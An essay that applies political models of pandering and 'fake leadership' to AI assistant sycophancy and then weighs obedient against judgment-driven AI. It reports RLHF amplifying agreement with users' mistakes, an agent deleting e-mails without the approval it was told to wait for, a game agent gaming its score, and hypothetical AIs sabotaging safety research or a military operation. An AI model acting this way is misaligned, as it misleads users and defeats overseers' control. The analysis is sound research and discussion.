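Morrier's *Challenger entry and electoral accountability* lets a potential challenger decide whether to run, and finds that this can make an incumbent's distortions either worse or milder. Raising the cost of running can also have either effect, so protecting incumbents from competition does not reliably cure pandering.

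### Fake leadership

The discussion so far has assumed that voters are equally likely to learn the truth after either policy, which is often unrealistic. If a president joins a foreign war, voters will probably see the result, but if he stays out, they may never find out how the war would have gone.

Suppose the public wants to stay out of a war, and the challenger has a 55% chance of being able. Voters learn which choice was right 90% of the time if the president goes to war, but only 10% of the time if he stays out. The president is less able, and his information favours staying out. He is 78% sure that the public is right. If he stays out, he keeps his seat only if he is right and voters learn it, which has a probability of about 8%. If he goes to war, he has a 20% chance of keeping his seat, because there is a 22% chance that his information is wrong, and voters would then have a 90%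 chance of finding out that war was right.

Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts called such a choice fake leadership. The president picks a policy that is unpopular and, as far as he can tell, worse, because it gives him his best chance of looking able. He overrides voters to serve himself, even though no donor or lobbyist has corrupted him. In this example, winning again must be worth about four and a half times as much to him as getting the decision right. Not every such president can do this, because staying out would then become a sign of ability. In equilibrium, less able presidents who favour staying out go to war about 9% of the time.

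A safe incumbent may defy the public for a different reason. Voters will keep him unless they catch him in a mistake, so he prefers the policy they are less likely to check. Suppose the challenger's chance is 45% and the chances of feedback are reversed, to 90% after the popular policy and 10% after the unpopular one. An incumbent who believes the popular policy is right would have an 80% chance of re-election if he chose it and a 92% chance if he chose the unpopular one. Such an official might start a thirty-year programme instead of repairing roads that everybody drives on.

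Both versions depend on voters learning more about one policy than the other. In a second model, Devdariani let voters choose whether to investigate how a policy had worked. When investigating took moderate effort, they generally did more of it after an unpopular choice. This could encourage officials to follow their own information, but it could also lead a strong incumbent to avoid risk by choosing a policy nobody would investigate. In this model, voters' choices about what to investigate sometimes caused pandering but never fake leadership. Fake leadership therefore requires some other difference in what voters learn about the two policies, such as the difference between what a war and a war avoided reveal, and that difference must outweigh voters' tendency to check unpopular decisions.

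Fake leadership is a problem for anyone who admires officials for defying public opinion, because defiance shows only that an official did not follow the polls on that occasion. A president who goes to war out of conviction and one who does it as a gamble take the same unpopular position and can give the same speech. If the war goes well, voters will credit both with foresight.

### What voters reward

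Voters are usually unsure of both an official's values and his ability. *Delegates or trustees?* (Fox and Shotts, 2009) models officials who differ in both. In the model, officials act as trustees if voters care most about competence and as delegates if voters care most about agreement.

Officials give voters whatever evidence they are looking for. A voter who wants an official with her own values can learn something from his choice of policy before its results are known, so an official who hopes to please her chooses what she would choose. If she wants a capable official instead, she looks for good results, and his best way to get them is to use what he knows, even when this leads him to a policy she would not have chosen.

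Fox and Shotts found that voters are most likely to select for competence when they have little doubt about officials' policy preferences. They also found that an official can win re-election as a trustee without sharing the voters' ideology. A conservative town might keep a left-wing treasurer for years because everyone knows her politics and the accounts always balance. An official who conceals her views to seem neutral may therefore get less freedom to use her judgment than one who admits them.

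Burke and Cruger argued about what a representative owes the people who elect him. In Fox and Shotts's model, the representative's own view of that duty hardly matters, because voters make him a delegate or a trustee by the way they vote. This result depends on voters being able to see, at least partly, how policies turn out. Few voters can judge the results of a foreign policy as easily as they can tell whether a treasurer's accounts balance.

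### Honest commentators who make mistakes

Most voters learn how a policy turned out from journalists and experts, who are sometimes wrong. In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters might not get feedback, but any feedback they got was accurate. Scott Ashworth and Shotts dropped the assumption of accuracy in a 2010 paper, *Does Informative Media Commentary Reduce Politicians' Incentives to Pander?*, which Snyder also describes. In their model, commentators are unbiased and do their best, and their commentary usually reduces pandering but increases it in some circumstances.

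The increase comes from what Ashworth and Shotts called an asymmetric burden of proof. An incumbent who makes the popular choice keeps his seat unless someone proves him wrong, while one who makes the unpopular choice keeps his seat only if someone proves him right. Voters follow this rule in the middle row of the table above. A fallible commentator can lead them to follow it in a race where they did not before.

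If the challenger is again weak, with a 45% chance of being able, and there is no feedback, voters keep the incumbent whichever policy he chooses. Even after an unpopular choice, he has a 47% chance of being able, so he has no reason to pander. Suppose a newspaper then comments on every decision and is right 60% of the time. If it criticises a popular choice, the incumbent still has a 50% chance of being able, by Bayes' rule, and voters keep him. If it criticises an unpopular choice, his chance of being able drops to 42%, and they dismiss him. A less able official who believes in the unpopular policy is now certain to survive if he panders, but has a 52% chance if he follows his belief. Even an able official who knows the unpopular policy is right has only a 60% chance of surviving if he chooses it, because the newspaper may criticise him by mistake.

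A more accurate newspaper solves the problem. In this example, once the newspaper is right more than about 72% of the time, its criticism is damaging enough to defeat even an official who made the popular choice, and the less able official again has his best chance if he follows his own information. If it is right less than about 54% of the time, voters can ignore it. The harm comes from commentary between these two levels, which is accurate enough to influence voters but not to override their original opinion.

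A newspaper that protects the government can also solve this problem. Snyder describes a "yes man" commentator, who criticises the incumbent only when there is overwhelming evidence of a mistake. If the newspaper finds such evidence in a fifth of mistaken decisions and otherwise keeps quiet, the official has a 92% chance of survival when he follows his belief and 88% when he panders. He behaves more honestly under this weaker scrutiny because he no longer has to fear false accusations. This doesn't justify a tame press in general, since Ashworth and Shotts left out partisan owners and voters who misread the news, and a newspaper that avoids false charges also omits many true ones.

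### What presidents and judges do

Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested some of this reasoning on presidential budgets. They took major issues on which pollsters had repeatedly asked the public about spending, and checked whether each president's proposal agreed with the public's answer. According to Newswise, a research news service, presidents agreed with the public on only 51% of the 235 budget issues. They agreed more than 90% of the time on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32% of the time on defence spending and foreign aid.

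Shotts and other researchers call the first group "doorstep issues" because people meet them in daily life. People also know a lot about these issues, so when presidents agree with the public on them, they may be responding to voters as they should. If presidents were mainly exploiting public ignorance, they would probably follow opinion most closely where voters know least. They did the reverse, perhaps because few voters base their vote on foreign aid.

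The effect of approval ratings fits the theory better. A president's rating affected whether he took the popular side only when an election was near. Presidents with average ratings then followed opinion most, and presidents took fewer popular positions the further their approval fell below 50% or rose above 60%. This is the pattern in the table, where officials pander in close races and follow their own judgment when far ahead or far behind.

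The evidence for this pattern is weaker than one would expect from 235 observations. A sitting president ran in only six elections between 1972 and 1999, so the finding about popularity depends mostly on a few campaigns. Warren, the standard example of a panderer, also fits the pattern poorly. He beat Roosevelt by nearly two to one, so unless he expected a much closer race, he could have vetoed the Levering Act without risking defeat. The budget data also don't show what presidents privately thought. Woon could control what participants privately believed in his laboratory, and they pandered less often than the theory predicts.

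Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne found that workers file fewer employment discrimination charges in American states that appoint judges than in states that elect them. They argued that elected judges are friendlier to employees, who greatly outnumber employers at the polls. As with electricity prices, the comparison shows that elections matter, but not which judges are right. States that elect judges also differ from the others in many ways, and workers' decisions to file charges are only indirect evidence of how judges rule.

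In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon avoided the problem of comparing states by following judges within Pennsylvania as their elections approached. In 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s, judges sentenced more harshly the closer they came to facing voters. Huber and Gordon attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect. Their explanation is that voters hear about a man who commits a robbery after a light sentence, but seldom about one who spent two unnecessary years in prison. Since the public and the law do not change with one judge's electoral calendar, this is some of the best evidence that elections alter decisions. It does not show which sentences the judges themselves thought right.

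### Polls as a sales tool

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that politicians start with policies that they or their party's activists and donors want. They then commission polls to find the words, images and arguments that will make those policies sound like what the public already believes. Politicians use this "crafted talk", as Jacobs and Shapiro called it, to look responsive without giving up the policy.

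Their main cases were Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health insurance in 1993 and 1994 and the programme that House Republicans pursued afterwards under Newt Gingrich. From interviews and internal White House records, they concluded that Clinton's advisers had largely settled the plan before pollsters tested how to present it. The official in Maskin and Tirole's model, by contrast, buys polls to find out which policy will save her seat.

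Crafted talk is a form of override, but Jacobs and Shapiro could not as easily show whether the officials who use it are self-serving or paternalistic. A president who uses it to sell a health plan may be serving his donors, or he may sincerely believe the plan will help voters.

They explained the distance between politicians and the public mainly by the growing influence of party activists and ideology. But candidates who care only about winning can also offer different platforms, as in the "anti-pandering" equilibrium of *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024). So an unpopular platform doesn't prove that a politician holds strong convictions or owes someone a favour.

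The figure of 51% agreement supports Jacobs and Shapiro's argument, since politicians who followed the polls should agree with the public much more often. But both their cases began far from a presidential election, when the theory of pandering also predicts that presidents will depart from public opinion. Jacobs and Shapiro accepted that politicians respond more to ordinary voters when a presidential election is near. Clinton vetoed two welfare bills that Republicans sent him, then signed a third in August 1996, less than three months before he stood for re-election. The third bill differed from the earlier ones, so his motive is open to argument, but his timing resembles Warren's.

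The title *Politicians Don't Pander* is therefore too broad. Jacobs and Shapiro's account probably fits ordinary national politics better than pandering does, especially on large reforms that a party has wanted for years. Pandering is more plausible shortly before elections, on decisions that voters can see but whose results they cannot yet judge.

Each account also makes the evidence for the other harder to interpret. In the formal models, voters' opinion is fixed before the official acts. If crafted talk can change that opinion, a president may appear to follow the public when he has persuaded it, and a researcher who compares budgets with polls would count this as responsiveness. Such persuasion can fail, though. Clinton's opponents tested their own messages against his health plan, public support for it fell, and Congress abandoned it in September 1994 without a floor vote in either house.

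## How far an AI assistant resembles an elected official

Maskin and Tirole wrote about constitutions, but their model of pandering requires only someone who knows more than the principal and whose future depends on the principal's approval. An AI assistant seems to fit that description, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) already applies Burke's distinction to language models that act for people. The pandering models could also help predict when the need for approval will corrupt an assistant's decisions, but only to the extent that the four numbers in the model have counterparts in AI.

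### The four numbers, translated

| | Elected official | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the popular action is right | Chance that the user's own view is right |
| π | Chance that the official wants what informed voters would want | Chance that the model's aims match the user's informed interests |
| δ | Value of staying in office, relative to getting her way now | Weight that training gives to approval |
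| q | Chance that voters learn whether the decision was right before they vote | Chance that a rater learns whether the advice was good before rating it |

The first number, p, the probability that the voters' opinion is right, is the easiest to apply to an AI assistant. A user is usually right about which present her sister would like and less often right about whether two medicines interact. But voters in the model are only as confident in their opinion as they should be, so p never falls below one half. A real user can be sure of something false, and on such questions an assistant that deferred to her would be right less than half the time.

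π is harder to define for a language model, since people disagree about whether a model has aims at all. For practical purposes, it can stand for the chance that the model's answers are directed at what the user would want if she were fully informed. This is separate from whether the model knows the answer. Maskin and Tirole's official always knows the answer, but a language model's response can be directed at what the user would want and still be wrong.

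A user can also believe part of what an assistant tells her, whereas a voter can only keep an official or dismiss her. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The safest rule is to accept the adviser's stated belief if it falls within a certain range, and otherwise to use the nearest end of that range. With a range of 20% to 70%, a user would treat a reported risk of 95% as 70%. The advice is sure to be worth having only if the probability that the adviser is truthful is above a threshold.

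The closest thing to δ is a setting that controls how far rewards can move a model from its starting behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call this setting β (unrelated to the discount factor in the formula for δ). In their idealised account, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

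Suppose a model endorses a certain mistake in 20% of its answers before this training, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than corrections. After training, the model would endorse the mistake 40% of the time with β at 1, and 65% with β at 2. If corrections scored one point higher instead, the rate would fall to 8% and 3% respectively. If the model had endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time before training, a reward favouring the mistake would raise the rate to only about 3% with β at 1, so a model that rarely endorses the mistake at the start is harder to corrupt.

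β therefore does only part of the work of δ. An official with a δ above 1 and no feedback follows every mistaken opinion, while a high β strengthens whatever raters reward, which may be honesty. There is also no threshold at which a model suddenly starts to pander.

As for q, raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing them a simulated outcome first, so that they rate a chatbot's advice partly by its consequences. This raises q only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered experiment by researchers at Bocconi, Stanford and Sciences Po, is designed to vary when people learn the correct answers, which comes close to varying q.

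### Three electorates

Voters hold the mistaken opinion, live with the decision and cast the vote. With AI, these roles can fall to different people.

Like a constituent, the user has opinions and lives with the consequences of the assistant's answers, but she has no vote. Objecting to an answer may change the next one, but it doesn't change the underlying model. She helps decide how the model will behave only if the developer later trains on her rating.

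Raters play the role of voters during training, but they have more power over the model than voters have over an official. An election can restrain or remove a noncongruent official, but it cannot change her preferences. Training changes how the model is disposed to answer, so raters influence π as well as δ, though they seldom bear the consequences of the advice they reward.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because she will favour answers that match her own mistakes. An independent rater may not share those mistakes, though he may still prefer the kinder reply. If the conjecture is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is more likely to produce sycophancy than training on ratings from an independent panel.

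Raters need not reward pandering, however. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models two chatbots that answer the same question and seek only to be chosen. One has the relevant information, and the other invents something plausible. An evaluator who knows a little about the subject tries to choose the informed one. In the best equilibrium for her, the informed chatbot tells the truth.

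That result holds only if, when both answers fit what she knows, she leans towards the one that seemed less likely beforehand. If she chose at random, safe answers would win too often and the incentive to pander would return. Under some assumptions, the uninformed chatbot still shifts its made-up answers towards what she already finds plausible. This is sycophantic but not pandering in the strict sense, because that chatbot has no better answer to suppress.

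Hörner and Onuchic's evaluator chooses between sources, one of which knows the answer. In ordinary RLHF, both answers often come from the same model, and in those cases a rater who picks the better answer is not choosing a better-informed system. Real raters would also have to give surprising answers the benefit of the doubt, which many people find difficult.

Customers who can leave are the most like voters, because they can keep or dismiss the product and may have used it long enough to see how its advice turned out. What they reward is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy and that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. But in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), the style of explanation that most improved users' accuracy came only third in their preferences. The dependence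 reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) would also help a flattering product keep its customers.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery and stopped using AI for emotional matters. But someone who never finds out that the advice was bad has no reason to leave. If the people who dislike flattery leave first, the remaining customers will be those most content with it, and a developer that listens only to them will hear few complaints.

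### Telling people what they hope is true

Maskin and Tirole's officials pander to what voters believe. An assistant might instead pander to what a user wants to be true, even if she suspects it is false. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model such an assistant in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper.

The AI in their model knows more than the user about some fact that affects her, such as whether a tariff would cost jobs in her town. Its objective is both to be accurate and to raise her perceived welfare, meaning how well off she thinks she is. Her perceived welfare depends on what she believes, so the AI can raise it by telling her good news that is untrue. This objective directly gives the AI an incentive to please her, without any need for an election.

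In a cruder example than theirs, a woman supports the tariff and hopes it is harmless, but it is equally likely to be harmful. A straightforward assistant gives her the right answer 90% of the time. An accommodating one warns her in only 50% of the cases where the tariff is harmful and 5% of the cases where it is harmless.

A sophisticated user knows how the accommodating assistant behaves. When it reassures her, she still puts the chance of harm at 34%, while the same reassurance from the straightforward assistant would have lowered it to 10%. Because she allows for the flattery, her beliefs are not too hopeful on average, but her best guess is right only 72.5% of the time instead of 90%. Discounting the reassurance does not recover the warnings that the assistant failed to give. Sophisticated users in Egorov and Sonin's model likewise filter out the predictable political slant but still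 learn less, because the answers depend less on the facts.

A naive user mistakes the accommodating assistant for the straightforward one. When it reassures her, she puts the chance that the tariff is harmful at 10%. Over many such questions, she would put the chance of harm at 32% on average when it is really 50%. An opponent of the tariff who gets the opposite slant can come away 90% sure that it is harmful. Egorov and Sonin show that political preferences can distort beliefs about facts in this way, leading to polarisation and radicalisation.

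They also find that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need accurate answers are the least likely to get them. More sophisticated users are better at interpreting advice, but their sophistication can make the advice worse. One likely reason is that when users discount good news, the AI gains by exaggerating it further.

Their most surprising result concerns echo chambers, in which people hear only what they already believe. The distortion matters most when a person's hopes and beliefs diverge. On this account, an accommodating assistant does more harm to a tariff supporter who fears the tariff will cost jobs than to one who is sure it won't.

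*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about long conversations. The simulated user suspects that the chatbot is sycophantic but does not know how sycophantic. If it agrees with her too often, she notices that its replies follow her own messages, and she stops trusting it. But despite her suspicion, she can still gradually become confident in a false belief. Both models are theoretical and cannot show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to doubt that warning users about flattery will be enough.

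### Where the comparison strains

A language model can still resemble an elected official even though it has no seat to lose and may not want anything, because selection produces the same behaviour without a wish for office. Similarly, a shop that restocks only what sold last month will fill up with popular goods.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and correction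 more common on the rest.

This is good evidence that a model can come to pander without wanting approval. It also limits the comparison with elected officials, because the pressure to please favoured true answers on most of these questions. The reward models that companies use privately may behave differently.

The assistant's lack of a wish for office matters more for remedies. A developer can design the reward so that it doesn't punish an unpopular choice, whereas voters cannot credibly promise to overlook one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false claims that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the example that started at 20%, the penalty would be one point. Applying it is difficult because a person or program must recognise which claims are false and when a vague answer amounts to agreement.

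The company behind the model does have interests of its own. Many users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* thought that developers make chatbots flattering on purpose to keep people engaged. Companies do have an incentive to do this, though the users' suspicion is not evidence of what developers intended. The company can be thought of as the official, with the model's behaviour as its policy and δ as the value of keeping a customer relative to giving her the best answer.

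An AI assistant has a developer with commercial interests, much as officials have parties and donors and Burke had patrons. The developer's wish to be liked encourages the assistant to pander, while its wish to sell other products encourages the assistant to override users' judgment for the developer's benefit. If a user asks which software to buy and the assistant gives a friendly recommendation for the developer's own, that could be pandering, an attempt to serve the developer, or honest advice.

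Another objection is that an assistant can ask the user what she wants, while an official needs a poll or an election. How much asking helps depends on the question. If a woman is deciding whether to repay a loan early, the assistant can ask how much she values being free of debt. She knows this better than anyone, and her answer helps the assistant give advice that serves her interests. If it asks whether she thinks early repayment is wise, it learns mainly which answer would please her. Maskin and Tirole's officials pay pollsters for that kind of information, but users give it to an assistant for free, which can make pandering easier.

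An assistant can, however, explain the costs of early repayment and then ask her again. Burke could not do that with each elector in Bristol, and doing so answers much of his complaint that instructions come before discussion. She also makes the final decision as long as the assistant only advises, but that changes when it acts. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers an assistant that sends e-mails and arranges meetings for its user, and holds that an AI acting as a representative has a duty of faithfulness. An assistant that asked her to approve every e-mail would save her little work. The more such systems do unsupervised, the more closely they resemble an elected official.

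Nor does one user's choice usually bind anyone else. A war commits the whole country, but a man who wants gentle comments on his poems can have them while his neighbour asks for harsh ones. For many private matters this removes the conflict between majority and minority, and with it Burke's argument that a member must sometimes sacrifice Bristol to the nation. (It doesn't remove the conflict when one person's request would harm another.)

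Training brings some of the conflict back. If most raters prefer gentle comments, the model will tend to be gentle with everyone, including people who would have chosen otherwise. Millions of people may also depend on the same model, which concentrates the risk of a bad one. Maskin and Tirole point out that voters who dislike risk do better with shorter terms, because two officials are less likely than one to be noncongruent throughout. If π is 0.8, a single judge who serves both periods gets both decisions wrong 20% of the time, while two judges chosen separately get both wrong 4% of the time, although the average number of right decisions is the same. If a million people hired separate advisers at those odds, about 200,000 would get a bad one, whereas if they all used one model, there would be a 20% chance that everyone got a bad one.

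A user can protect herself a little by consulting several models. Maskin and Tirole describe a similar safeguard in election campaigns. If many candidates each pledge only what they truly favour, voters can infer the right action from the majority of pledges. But the inference fails if candidates will pledge anything to win. Several sycophantic assistants would likewise all agree with the user, and she might mistake this for independent confirmation.

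AI assistants also lack a check that politicians face, the risk of embarrassment if they promise opposite things in two towns. Each user sees only her own conversation, so she can't easily discover that the assistant told someone else the opposite. *AI Pandering*, an audit that used invented users with different politics, found that pandering was strongest with those who had the most extreme views.

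### Asking the same question twice

Nobody could rerun Earl Warren's decision on the Levering Act without the election, but researchers can do something very similar with a model. They ask it a question neutrally, then ask again with a cue such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one suggests that the user's opinion displaced a better answer, whereas a model that is wrong both times may only lack the relevant knowledge. Sycophancy counts as pandering only if the model would have answered differently without the cue.

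Models often give different answers to the same question, so the test requires many attempts. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of neutral attempts and 35% of attempts with the cue. Only the extra 25 percentage points can be evidence of pandering. Some of that increase may be reasonable if the cue contained information, such as a nurse's account of what she has seen on her ward.

The test can also miss flattery that occurs without a cue. A model that praises every novel will praise one submitted without comment, so a researcher who compared only the neutral and hopeful versions would find no difference. The researcher could add a version in which the user says she dislikes the book and suspects it is bad. If the praise then disappears, the model was probably flattering her in the neutral version too.

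When a question has no known answer, a model can be tested by comparing its replies to users who lean opposite ways. For each of 30 decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote opening messages from two opposite leanings and sent them to 54 models from eight companies, besides the one in their main experiment. Another model counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each reply. A model that favours whichever side the user is on is responding to her, whatever the right decision may be. The count is rough because the counting model found no considerations on either side in about a quarter of cases, and Conlon and Schwardmann treated those replies as balanced.

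Egorov and Sonin suggest varying what users say they want independently of what they say they believe. A researcher could present the assistant with two supporters of a tariff, one who expects it to eliminate jobs and one who expects it to be harmless, and then with two opponents who differ in the same way. In their model, the pattern of answers shows how much the advice still depends on the facts, even though the researcher cannot change them.

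None of these comparisons shows that human approval caused the behaviour, because a model might have learned to agree with people from its pretraining text. To identify the cause, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on human approval (RLHF). Shapira and colleagues made one such comparison and found that the model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF.

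## The case for obeying and the case for judging

Even if developers could train away sycophancy, they would still have to decide what an assistant should do when its user seems to be wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill described two extremes to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. At one, AI is like a hammer, an extension of its owner's will whether he wants to hit a nail or someone's head. At the other, it has goals entirely of its own and might help people only if they paid it. MacAskill thinks the interesting question is where AI should fall between the two. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson describe the current debate as one over whether AI systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". The labels are a little unfair, because people who favour obedience usually think it is the ethical choice.

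### Authority, correction and power

One argument for obedience is that people have authority over their own affairs. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Suppose a woman wants to spend her savings on an old boat. A good assistant would warn her that the engine is failing, but if she still wants the boat, the decision is hers, even if she is wrong. An assistant that withheld her offer without telling her would wrong her even if it saved her money.

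People, such as the borrower who wants to be free of debt, also tend to know their own goals better than anyone else does. That is a reason for an assistant to defer to them about their goals, but not about facts such as whether two medicines interact. If someone understands the danger of combining the medicines and takes them together anyway, the only reason to respect her choice is her authority to make it.

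Another argument is that people can more easily see and correct an obedient system's errors. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, describes a security researcher at Meta who used an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. She told it to suggest e-mails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them. She knew at once that this was an error because she had told it to wait. If she had asked it to manage her inbox as it thought best, she would have had to work out which deletions were mistakes.

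Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, one of the main defences of AI judgment, concedes that the same argument applies to far more serious failures. It describes a hypothetical case in which researchers catch an AI system sabotaging AI safety research. If developers had built the system only to follow instructions, this would be clear evidence that something was badly wrong with it. But a system trained to act for the good of society might have sabotaged the research because it believed the work would help someone build secret loyalties into later models. Forethought proposes ranking such good intentions below flat prohibitions on deception and sabotage. Sabotage would then still show that the system was faulty, though not how dangerous the fault was.

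*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could match people at most intellectual work. Developers could build an obedient system without first solving ethics, and they could question, stop and retrain it as it became more capable. A system that only partly met their aims could help them build a better one. This depends on capabilities growing slowly enough for people to notice a problem and act on it.

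Judgment also concentrates power. When one model applies the same judgment to millions of people, the company that trained it has influence over all their decisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns of "a tyranny of creator values" from a single powerful system that tries to satisfy the preferences of all humanity. Ordinary assistants pose a milder form of this danger. Even a developer with a public-spirited mission has to raise capital and obey its country's laws, and both can affect what its model treats as good judgment.

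But obedience can concentrate power too. A ruler who wants to persecute his opponents needs police, clerks and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If he could replace them with obedient machines, he would not have to persuade anyone. Forethought counts refusals by AI systems as a significant check on bad actors. So the argument about power favours obedience when a model serves millions of people with roughly equal influence, and judgment when one person commands a million copies of it.

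Even then, disobedience may not achieve much. In a scenario from Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a military AI system reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and the government switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. The scenario is invented, but the incentive is realistic, because customers who can choose their AI supplier can choose one whose model won't refuse.

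### From instructions to values

The case for judgment begins with the fact that nobody can carry out an instruction without interpreting it. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI system could align with and found a problem with each.

| Target | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literal obedience can be disastrous |
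| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | I may be addicted, spiteful or resigned to a bad life |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Someone has to work out what that is, and it could still be harmful |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What is best for me may wrong other people |
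| Values | What it morally ought to do, as I or society define it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Suppose a man tells an assistant to order him a case of wine every week. An assistant that followed his instructions literally would keep ordering while he was abroad for a month, and one that followed his intentions would stop. One guided by his revealed preferences might notice that he drinks more after a bad week at work and send two cases. One guided by his informed preferences would consider what he would want if he understood his latest blood test, and one guided by his interests might cancel the order. One guided by values might also consider whether he owed the money to his children.

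Almost nobody argues that an assistant should follow instructions literally. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score, and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Supporters of obedience therefore usually want an assistant to do what the user means. Even this takes some judgment, but the user remains the authority on whether the assistant understood her correctly.

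Gabriel's objections are most damaging when an assistant relies on revealed preferences, even though watching what people do looks like a modest next step. Many different sets of aims could explain the same behaviour, and behaviour shows little about what people would want in rare situations such as emergencies. People also want things that harm them, and some want to control how others live. Some may have learned to want little because they have always been deprived. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that what people click on is an inadequate guide to what they value. The man with the wine shows why an assistant that studies a user's habits can serve him worse than one that does as he says.

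Informed preferences correspond to congruence. But an assistant has to guess what a user's informed preferences are, and the user can reasonably deny that the guess describes her. Being informed also doesn't guarantee good aims. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and reason perfectly about means while pursuing any end, including his own harm.

Gabriel thinks people agree more widely about interests, which include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. Because autonomy is one of these interests, an assistant that pursued a user's interests would have to count overruling her as a harm, and that harm might often outweigh the benefit. This partly supports obedience, but someone who believes in the user's authority would say that the decision is hers and that the assistant has no right to weigh her autonomy against her health.

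Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, because principles can combine a person's right to direct the system with limits that protect other people. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, regardless of which moral theory is true. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to some other end. Developers could then learn about users' values by asking them how they made particular choices.

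### Preferences and the good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from reasons and values, which a system misses if it records only the preferences. Some options are also hard to compare. A woman choosing between a job abroad and living near her ailing father may not prefer either, but a system that assigns each option a score has to rank them or treat them as equal.

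Preferences also change, and not always because people have learned something. A man may go to the opera every month hoping he will come to love it. If he does, his new tastes are no better informed than his old ones, so an assistant that aims to serve his informed preferences still can't tell which tastes to serve. An assistant that tried only to satisfy his current preferences might change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

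Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should meet the standards of its role, as a good librarian does. It should not assume it knows what a person wants, and when a choice is hard, it should help her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It should respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and also respect other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them. They point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy. Raters given these instructions can still mistake agreement for help.

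This account explains well why an assistant should not try to run someone's life. It is less clear about what to do when a person's values conflict with their request. Suppose a woman who is trying to give up smoking asks where she can buy cigarettes at midnight. If the assistant puts her values first, it might refuse or try to talk her out of it, which would be paternalism. If it puts her request first, it will help her do something she has said she wants to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the standards of the role for society to negotiate, which has the advantage of letting her know beforehand what the assistant would do.

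### Acting for other people

Most of these arguments concern one person's own good. Forethought argues that AI systems should also act to benefit other people without being asked, even at a slight cost to the user. Its examples include a city planner who warns that a new housing development might flood and suggests better drainage. If AI systems come to do much of the work in companies and governments, such small acts could have a large combined effect.

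Most of Forethought's examples involve speaking up, which leaves the decision with the person in charge. A planner who points out the flood risk doesn't override anyone, as they would by secretly redrawing the plans. Offering unrequested advice is therefore much easier to justify than acting on it.

Forethought accepts that a company could pass off its own values as the public good, or train a model to steer opinion on regulation. It would limit AI systems to uncontroversial aims, which rules out taking a side on abortion, and have companies publish those aims. It suggests that behaviour might count as uncontroversial if users as a whole would choose it for everyone's models. This test is sensible in easy cases, but even drainage improvements raise house prices, and people who need a cheap house may not agree that the improvements are worth the money.

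Forethought also suggests that a model trained only to be helpful might take on the character of a sociopath, because few people in its training text other than sociopaths would do whatever they were asked without caring about the consequences. Forethought is unsure how compelling this argument is.

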